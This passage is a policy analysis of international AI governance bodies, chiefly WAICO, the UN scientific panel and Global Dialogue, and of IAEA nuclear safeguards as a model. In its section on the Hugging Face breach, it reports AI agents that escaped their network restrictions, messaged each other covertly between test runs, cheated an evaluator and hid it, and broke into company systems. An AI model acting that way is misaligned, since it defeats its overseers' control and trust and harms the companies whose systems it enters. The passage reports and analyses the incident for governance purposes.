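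China also treats existing bodies as the main standard-setters. The plan names the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). WAICO is therefore more likely to help members prepare for work in those bodies and apply their standards than to replace them. But Ma Zhaoxu said WAICO would begin by drafting its own technical and ethical guidelines, which suggests that it may also do some standard-setting itself.

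### How norms spread without binding force

Countries that agree on a draft early can have a large effect on an international standard. The Korea Times (2026) reports that South Korea and four other countries plan to draft AI standards together and submit them to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Kim Dae-ja, the head of South Korea's standards agency, presents the arrangement as a counterweight to the United States and China. WAICO has enough members to do the same, but many of them have few specialists to send to technical committees, so Chinese engineers would probably write most of the drafts.

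Trade law can give a voluntary standard some legal effect. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. If a WAICO draft became an ISO standard, it could influence compulsory rules even in countries outside WAICO.

Members do not need identical laws for this to work. Bennett School (2026), a report from the University of Cambridge, describes a "functional equivalence" between different approaches to AI governance. The European Union relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, for example, while ASEAN uses voluntary standards and notifications to users. The report concludes that the effect of rules matters more than their form. This is encouraging for WAICO, which could recommend a result and let each member choose how to achieve it. The argument is less convincing for dangers that cross borders, where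 one country's failure to follow a voluntary standard may harm all the others.

Training shapes norms more slowly. An official who spends a month in Shanghai learning to assess AI systems will come home with the course's checklists, technical terms and contacts, and will probably start from them if asked to draft a national guideline two years later. The 5,000 training places that Xi pledged could have this effect even if the trainers don't intend it, and courses in Brussels or Washington would be just as likely to.

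Open models carry their developers' norms. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters others may download, modify and deploy, even if the developer keeps some of the training data or process private. The developer decides which languages the model handles well and which requests it refuses. Users can change these choices, but doing so takes skill and money, and many will leave them alone. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese open model may therefore adopt some Chinese decisions about acceptable content without debating them.

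The ministry also gains some independence, because a foreign government can't easily take away a model the ministry has downloaded. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's open-source approach with American export controls on advanced chips and model weights. CEIAS similarly argues that abrupt changes in American policy could make China seem the more predictable partner. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous, so if WAICO promotes open source, it would need a policy on which models are too risky to publish.

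WAICO can also help its members prepare common positions for the UN. Thirty-eight states are too few to carry a vote in the General Assembly, where 97 of the 193 members make a majority. But if they arrive with an agreed text, they can set the starting point for negotiations and seek the remaining votes from other developing countries. CEIAS expects this to be one of WAICO's main uses for China, which would gain a "standing constituency" for its positions. Magliveras suggests that the UN might also invite WAICO itself to take part in discussions on AI. However, no known provision obliges members to vote together, and governments such as Brazil and Indonesia have their own views on technology policy.

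### An example from public procurement

Governments buy a great deal of software and can set conditions when they do. China's Action Plan encourages public authorities to lead in using reliable AI, including in health care, and to assess its safety regularly. A voluntary WAICO standard could become a requirement for suppliers in practice if, for example, Zambia's government made it a condition of a purchase.

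Suppose a WAICO committee drafts a standard for AI that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It requires developers to publish the system's accuracy on images from African hospitals, deliver results in an open data format, keep patient records on servers in the buyer's country and allow an annual safety test. The Council adopts the standard by consensus, but adoption alone does not oblige any member to act.

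Zambia's health ministry then wants such a system for its hospitals and copies the standard into its invitation to bidders. Every company that wants the contract must comply. If the winner moves patient records abroad, the ministry can cancel the contract under Zambian law. The obligation comes from the contract, and WAICO plays no part in enforcing it. If the ministry ignores the standard and buys a cheaper system, it breaks no duty to WAICO.

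The effect grows when other members copy the conditions. If the required tests cost a company $200,000 and the Zambian contract is worth $1 million, testing would take up a fifth of the revenue, and many foreign companies would not bid. If twenty members offered similar contracts under one standard, a company could pay for the tests once and compete for contracts worth $20 million. The tests would then cost one per cent of the total. Patients in small countries could get better products, and companies would have a reason to follow the standard without a treaty requiring it.

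Who benefits most depends on the details. Chinese companies would have an advantage if their engineers helped write the tests, because their products would probably pass first. The open data format would reduce that advantage, since it would let Zambia change suppliers without losing its records. A member that cares about its independence should therefore pay more attention to the committee's work on data formats than to speeches at the Council.

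Buyers' power is also limited. Zambia can refuse an unsafe diagnostic system, but a purchasing standard gives it no say over an experimental model that a company trains only for its own use.

### A forum without powers?

Critics call WAICO a forum without powers, with good reason, because it can't order a developer to stop or check whether a member has told the truth. CEIAS doubts that WAICO will do much to shape governance principles directly, and expects China to gain more from new partners and support at the UN. Little in the known articles would reassure someone who mainly fears catastrophic accidents.

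WAICO's defenders mostly address a different complaint. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that governance has fallen behind the technology, is badly fragmented and gives developing countries far too little representation. It calls cooperation urgent and cites China's quick ratification as evidence of sincerity. Xinhua reported that President Tokayev of Kazakhstan sees WAICO as a potential leading institution in global AI. These defenders have a stake in WAICO, since China hosts it and Tokayev wants a regional office. But the commentary is right that developing countries are underrepresented, and a body can improve that without inspectors.

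Support has also come from outside the membership. The 2025 *Nature* editorial "China is leading the world on AI governance" called it in all countries' interests to create such a body and urged governments to join. It appeared before any government had signed the founding agreement, so it endorsed the idea but not the terms. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, voiced support for an international consortium on emerging risks at that year's Shanghai conference, according to Outlook Business. That does not amount to endorsing WAICO, whose agreement has the least detail on those risks.

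A better defence is that forums can take on harder tasks, as the International Maritime Organization did when its members added pollution to its work. WAICO's Council has the voting rules and the right to create committees that it would need to do the same. But China so far has no reason to let other members set conditions on Chinese developers, who are the only ones in any member country building AI near the frontier. If a WAICO safety standard made a Chinese company delay a release, that would be strong evidence that the organization had become more than a forum.

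## What do the United Nations and other international bodies do about AI?

WAICO is new, and many other bodies already work on AI governance. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference, the Council of Europe has a treaty, and national safety institutes test models before release. There are also summits, OECD principles and many declarations. Most of this work is voluntary, and none of the bodies involved can inspect a data centre in another country.

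### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology in which they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. Eleven months later, the UN General Assembly set out the details in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, UN employees cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Each year the Panel publishes a summary of existing research, along with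 briefs on particular topics if it thinks they are needed. These must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can explain what a safety test detects but can't tell governments to require one. Like WAICO, it deals only with civilian AI.

The consensus of 2025 ended early in 2026, when the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of Panel members. He had chosen 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the new conference a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the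 United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Although the United States lost the vote, most of the leading companies in the industry the Panel has to study are American.

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. Its main message is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well but may miss their chance if they wait for certainty (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The Panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence,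 according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The Panel's first brief, in September 2026, dealt with an accident involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed restrictions on their network access. They exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Panel's summary page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) reports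 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool that nobody had designed for that purpose.

The Panel drew two lessons in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio said researchers had long expected people to lose control of an AI system when three things coincide: its goal differs from what its developers intended, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It reviewed practices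 from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, without recommending any.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate routes and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They would rather see governments hold companies liable for the damage. They also criticize the Panel for using the language of human motives, for instance when it says agents made a "sacrifice" for the group.

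The critics have a point about responsibility, and the Panel's first lesson supports them. But the Panel did discuss civil liability, including how hard it may be to prove what caused the harm or to make one firm pay for a very large loss. Liability also doesn't explain why a company's training produces such agents. A company that expects to pay for the next breach has a strong reason to find out, and it will need the kind of research that the Panel summarized.

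A bigger weakness is the Panel's limited access to information. The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, and wider research. Its founding resolution gives it no right to demand records or interview engineers, so it might have had nothing to write about if both companies had disclosed nothing.

### The Global Dialogue

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that meets once a year for up to two days. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups take part. The forum's main product is a summary written by two co-chairs.

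The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just over a week before the WAICO signing. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Their inclusion is the best argument for the Dialogue, since WAICO has 38 founders and the older groups of rich countries are smaller still or admit others only as guests.

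The organizers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. WAICO's agreement has the same priorities as these governments, which helps explain its appeal. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, described the fear behind those priorities in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026). He said AI is developing so fast that countries left behind may never catch up.

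The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies (ODET). One is that AI's opportunities need weighing against its risks and that countries need capacity as well as access. Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. Governments can easily agree on these points and still disagree about who should pay.

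The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, could matter more. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result won't be binding, but it will be the first text from this process that governments have to negotiate. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact, at the session that begins in September 2027.

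Money is also a problem, because the resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources" and invites voluntary donations, which must be public. WAICO, by contrast, will be able to charge its members annual contributions.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has produced a treaty on AI, a framework convention dated 5 September 2024 that is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The full text is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The EU, the Council of Europe's members and the non-member states that helped draft the convention may sign it. Other countries can join later by invitation if every existing party agrees.

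Parties must apply the convention to public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The EU plans to meet this duty through its AI Act.

If a welfare office uses an AI system to decide who loses a benefit, and the system could significantly affect human rights, the government must make sure that the system is documented, that the people affected can learn enough to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Parties to the treaty must also manage risks throughout a system's life and consider whether to ban some uses. Many of these duties are qualified by the words "as appropriate", which gives governments a lot of discretion.

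The convention also has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so most work on an unreleased frontier model would be exempt. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers the OpenAI tests, which involved unreleased models but reached another company's data.

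Compliance with the convention depends on reports and national supervisors. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must also have at least one independent body with the powers and money to oversee compliance. The convention provides for no outside inspectors or penalties, so a government that appoints a weak supervisor and submits an overly favorable report would face criticism at most.

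The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify, which would count towards the five but not as one of the three Council members. The Council's Secretary General, as depositary, keeps the list of parties. Serbia and Georgia belong to the Council and have also signed WAICO's agreement, so a government can take part in both projects.

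### Summits, institutes and the OECD

A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. France hosted one in February 2025 and India in February 2026. The summits have no founding treaty or fixed membership, and the host chooses the emphasis. Their names roughly reflect how the emphasis changed, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's "Action" summit and India's "Impact" summit.

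Their most durable product is the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments announced it at Bletchley and modeled it on the UN's climate panel, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*. Discussing the 2026 edition that February, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a major change from the year before, Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports. Bengio leads both this international review of AI science and the UN's. The UN's review has a wider subject and answers to the General Assembly, but the two overlap a good deal.

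President Emmanuel Macron said that by November 2026, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security. He wants companies to have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. If this condition applied in large markets, the Call would have more force than most declarations governments have signed so far.

Several governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to work together on testing, but national institutes still do the testing. In May 2026 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had reached similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. These agreements are the closest thing to inspections of frontier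 models, but they are between companies and one government, and they give other countries no right to see the results.

Singapore, which has its own institute, also brings scientists together to decide which safety research is most urgent. It held its second such meeting in May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the participants updated the previous year's list to account for more capable and widely used agents.

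The OECD adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019. It also runs a reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, in which companies voluntarily describe how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The framework was updated in May 2026 with new sources of data. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts when they met a month later at Évian, France. That is a poor sign, because the scheme depends on political attention to keep companies reporting. The OECD's classification of AI incidents may be more useful, because countries can't compare their incident figures unless they count the same things.

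### The Barbados summit

At the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). In November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part on 23 November, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

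The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main reported request is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, so that every country could have a basic amount of compute. These details come from Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

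Capacity and safety are linked. In a brief on capacity building published the day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel noted that AI models perform far worse in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. A developer in California may never find these faults. People who speak the language have to test for them, and they need training and computers to do it.

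In a separate and more ambitious request, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Poorer countries would get help implementing it. Xinhua reports that he wanted states to develop the framework within a year and to establish credible, independent oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) gives the same deadline.

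A year is very little time, given that UN members took about 17 months from deciding to create a scientific panel to appointing its members, and the Panel can't give orders to anyone. The United States already regards the Panel as overreach, and it would have to accept much more under a framework with real oversight. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the request. The press accounts don't mention any institution that would do the overseeing.

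In Bridgetown, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" by the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. A small country can write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty. But a large AI company could decline to sell to Barbados, so the condition would work better if many governments insisted on it together.

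### The missing function

The table sorts each body's work by the four functions of an international AI body.

| Body | Science | Forum | Standards and capacity | Verification and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Annual report and briefs | Presents its report to the Dialogue | Evidence for training programmes | None |
| Global Dialogue | Hears the Panel's report | Open to all UN members | Discussion only | None |
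| Council of Europe convention | None | Conference of the Parties | Binding duties on human rights | Governments' own reports and national supervisors |
| AI summits | *International AI Safety Report* | Irregular, led by the host | Voluntary pledges | None |
| Network of institutes | Research on testing | Specialists only | Shared testing methods | National tests, by agreement with companies |
| OECD | Data on AI incidents | Mostly wealthy democracies | Principles and a reporting framework | Companies' own voluntary reports |
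| WAICO | None of its own | Council of members | Main purpose | None |

No body in the table verifies from outside whether a country is keeping to limits on AI development, and none can enforce such limits. If governments agreed that no company may train a model above a certain size without an independent safety test, the Dialogue could debate the rule, the Panel could summarize the research behind it, and the OECD could collect the companies' own accounts. But if one government suspected that a laboratory in another country was breaking the rule, it could not ask any of these bodies to inspect it. The UN had a chance to start filling this gap in 2024, when the Secretary-General's advisory body considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

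The missing function would have mattered most in the OpenAI case. An international inspector with access to the test logs might have spotted the agents' messages, or at least been able to tell other governments afterwards whether the company's account was complete.

### Does WAICO duplicate the UN?

Critics say that China is building a rival to the UN's work. Tanner and colleagues describe WAICO as part of an "alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Participants in a closed discussion that they summarize said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments. China replies that WAICO supports the UN. WAICO's founding agreement lists supporting the UN as one of its functions, and Guterres attended the signing.

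Ten of WAICO's first 29 signatories, more than a third, were African, so the participants were wrong to criticize it for having few African members. They were right that no Western power had signed and that the agreement contains few firm commitments.

WAICO overlaps with the UN more in some functions than in others. It has no scientific panel, so it doesn't compete with the UN's. Its Council will discuss many of the same subjects as the Global Dialogue, but among a much smaller group of countries. WAICO will also have a permanent secretariat to follow up on decisions, which the Dialogue can't do as a two-day annual conference.

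The UN and WAICO overlap most in capacity building. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched an AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state and the chief executives of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Kazakhstan and Togo are represented on the commission and have also signed WAICO's agreement. A ministry in Togo may soon have several organizations offering to train the same few officials. But the UN's programmes are short of money, and a country with too few engineers is unlikely to mind a second offer of training. Duplication would do more harm if the courses taught incompatible standards.

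China is also not the only government to work outside the UN. Pax Silica, the American supply chain initiative that many of WAICO's non-signatories have joined, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. The OECD and the G7 are not UN bodies either. Criticism of China for working outside the UN therefore applies equally to the United States, which has also voted against the UN's panel. Several participants in the discussion made the fairer criticism that WAICO and Pax Silica together may encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

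The charge of duplication is weak as a description of what WAICO may do, but stronger as a worry about how China might use it. The founding agreement's promise to support the UN was easy to make, so the consultations for the 2027 Dialogue will be a better test. If WAICO's members bring proposals there and accept changes from countries outside the group, the organization will have kept that promise. The critics will have been right if the members instead settle their positions in Shanghai and refuse to change them in New York.

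## How does the IAEA work, and how well has it worked?

The IAEA, based in Vienna, has sent inspectors into countries to check their nuclear material for more than sixty years. None of the bodies that deal with AI can send inspectors into another country, so people who want AI inspections usually start from the IAEA's example. Its inspectors are good at checking what governments have declared but have been much worse at finding what governments hid, and they can't force a government to stop breaking the rules.

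### A promoter first

The first plan for controlling nuclear energy was far more ambitious than today's IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed at the UN that an international authority own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council member could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and would not surrender its veto, so the Baruch Plan failed.

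President Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Governments would contribute nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity generation. This was much easier to agree on. Eighty-two states took part in the conference on the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, and seventy signed it on 26 October 1956, according to Bechhoefer and Stein's *Atoms for Peace* (1957).

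The Statute entered into force in July 1957. It required 18 ratifications, including at least three from a group of five: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. So the agency could not start until some of the countries with nuclear technology had joined. WAICO needs only three ratifications in all.

The IAEA's main purpose was to promote atomic energy. Under its Statute, its objective is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". Safeguards come fifth in the Statute's list of seven functions, after research, supplies, the exchange of information and training. They applied to material and equipment that governments obtained through the agency, and to anything else a government chose to submit. The Statute did not require a country to allow inspections of a reactor it had built without the agency's help.

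Compulsory inspection came from a separate treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the NPT, five states may have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, they gain the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

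The agency existed for 13 years before most of its members had to accept wide inspections, which bears on whether WAICO could ever acquire its own inspectors. The IAEA has also continued to promote nuclear technology, including for cancer treatment, which gives many developing countries a better reason to belong than the inspections do. When Director General Rafael Grossi opened its annual conference in September 2026, he praised cancer specialists working in Africa as well as the "silent work" of inspectors, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

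### Who decides, and who pays

All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference admits new members, approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 countries on the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board chooses the other 13 for their advanced nuclear technology, taking region into account. The leading nuclear countries therefore sit on the Board almost permanently, which gives them a reason to take the agency seriously.

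The Board runs the agency between conferences. It decides most questions by simple majority and the size of the budget by two-thirds, and no member has a veto. The Director General heads the third organ, the Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. Its staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. In Hooghe and Marks' terms, members have accepted a good deal of both pooling and delegation.

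Members pay for safeguards through compulsory contributions, on a scale based on the UN's. A member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote. Much of the agency's help to developing countries depends on the Technical Cooperation Fund. In September 2026, Guterres asked governments to provide "predictable and sustainable" money for the fund. This arrangement makes funding for inspection more secure than funding for promotion, even though promotion was the original purpose.

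An inspector who finds a violation cannot announce it to the world. The Statute lays down this path:

1. The inspector reports to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether the state has violated its obligations. If so, it calls on the state to put things right at once.
3. The Board reports the violation to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
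4. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

Those penalties do little to deter a government that has decided to build a bomb. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions on behalf of the whole UN, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Those five are also the only states the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

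The IAEA has a fairly low burden of proof. Under its agreements with NPT parties, its Board can report to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that all nuclear material is still in peaceful use. The agency does not have to show that missing material went into a weapon or identify who took it.

### Safeguards, step by step

The process starts with a *declaration*. A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons makes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It then lists all its nuclear material, describes the design of its nuclear facilities, and reports later changes. The state must keep its own accounts, and the inspectors' first job is to check them.

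IAEA inspectors use *material accounting*, which resembles a warehouse stocktake. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they count items such as fuel rods and containers of powder, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the state's declaration and the operator's records.

*Seals and cameras* cover the time between visits. Inspectors put a seal on a container or a storeroom door and leave a camera running. If the seal is unbroken when they return and the pictures show nothing odd, they can rely on the earlier count. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". If inspectors lose it, they have to measure all the material again, and they may not be able to find it.

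*Inspections* have to be frequent enough to catch a theft before anyone can turn the material into a weapon. The agency aims to detect within a month the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, as it reminded Iran in a July 2025 letter (IAEA 2025). The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. That averages a little over two per site, so the agency also has to rely heavily on seals and cameras.

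All of this concerns declared material. In 1997 the Board approved the *Additional Protocol*, an extra agreement meant to help inspectors find undeclared activities. A state that accepts it must tell the agency about uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, including at places that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more locations at short notice and take dust samples, which a laboratory can test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

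The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and it greatly affects what the IAEA can conclude. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol in force, the agency could confirm for 2024 only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use, according to an IAEA article republished by Energy Jobline (2025). For another 61 states, it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed, which takes years even when the government cooperates.

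### How much can go missing?

Inspectors measure how large a loss matters using the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium it is 8 kg, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, which quotes the agency's glossary. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the explosion. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture, so they are larger than the amount that ends up in the bomb.

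The difference between the accounts and the stock that inspectors actually measure is called *material unaccounted for* (MUF), as the European Nuclear Society explains. The formula is a simple balance:

**MUF = (beginning stock + additions − removals) − ending stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. According to its records, it should then have 600 kg. If inspectors measure 590 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

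The missing 10 kg doesn't prove theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A 10 kg shortfall would be well within that margin.

Inspectors could do better by measuring more precisely. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the usual statistical rule requires the standard error of the balance to be below about 2.4 kg (8 ÷ 3.3). That is 0.03 per cent of the year's plutonium, about a thirtieth of the error at the plant in the example.

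They could also draw up the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through the plant each time.

| Balances per year | Plutonium handled in each period | 1% uncertainty | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |
| 4 | 2,000 kg | 20 kg | 2.5 |
| 12 | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 0.8 |

Monthly balances make it harder to take enough plutonium for a bomb at once, but a thief can still take a little every month. Random errors partly cancel out over the year, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kg (6.7 kg times the square root of 12). Errors that repeat, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, do not cancel out, and they bring the total back to 80 kg. Stopping a plant every month to measure its contents is also expensive. Cameras and seals help because a thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts.

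Specialists disagree about how much these gaps matter. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that an advisory group gave the IAEA numerical detection goals in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. But *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits an argument by a specialist named Miller that it is reasonable to judge safeguards by whether they meet the goals. Miller seems right, because a government deciding whether it can trust its neighbour needs to know how much plutonium could vanish unnoticed, even if the goals aren't requirements.

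### What the inspectors missed

The IAEA's worst failures have mostly been failures to detect secret activities, rather than errors in measuring declared material. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha in the 1980s without finding anything seriously wrong with the declared material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers in the country. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the routine inspections had not covered. The Additional Protocol was largely a response to this discovery.

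Syria hid a nuclear reactor in the eastern province of Deir el-Zour. The site became public knowledge only after Israel bombed it in 2007, according to ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026), an Associated Press report. Bashar al-Assad's government levelled the ruins and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. After that government fell, the new one let inspectors in, and by the end of August 2026 excavation had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor.

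Inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a different site, which the new government had reported to the agency in July. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" to reach it (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The agency has since installed cameras there. This is a limited success, because it came nearly two decades after the bombing and depended on a government that wanted to be inspected.

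The IAEA also failed to detect Iran's early nuclear work. Iran began a secret programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Iranian whistleblowers revealed it, according to Wasil's *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). In Iraq, Syria and Iran, the decisive information came from a war, a foreign government or insiders, and inspectors were then very useful in working out the details.

### Findings without consequences

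North Korea is the clearest case of inspectors doing their job and other governments failing to respond effectively. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA analysed samples and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea refused the agency's request to visit two suspected waste sites, and in April 1993 the Board reported the matter to the Security Council.

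The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production, which lasted until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006. The UN imposed sanctions over the test, but by then North Korea already had the weapon. The IAEA still plans to be ready to return "if and when requested", according to its *Safeguards in 2025*.

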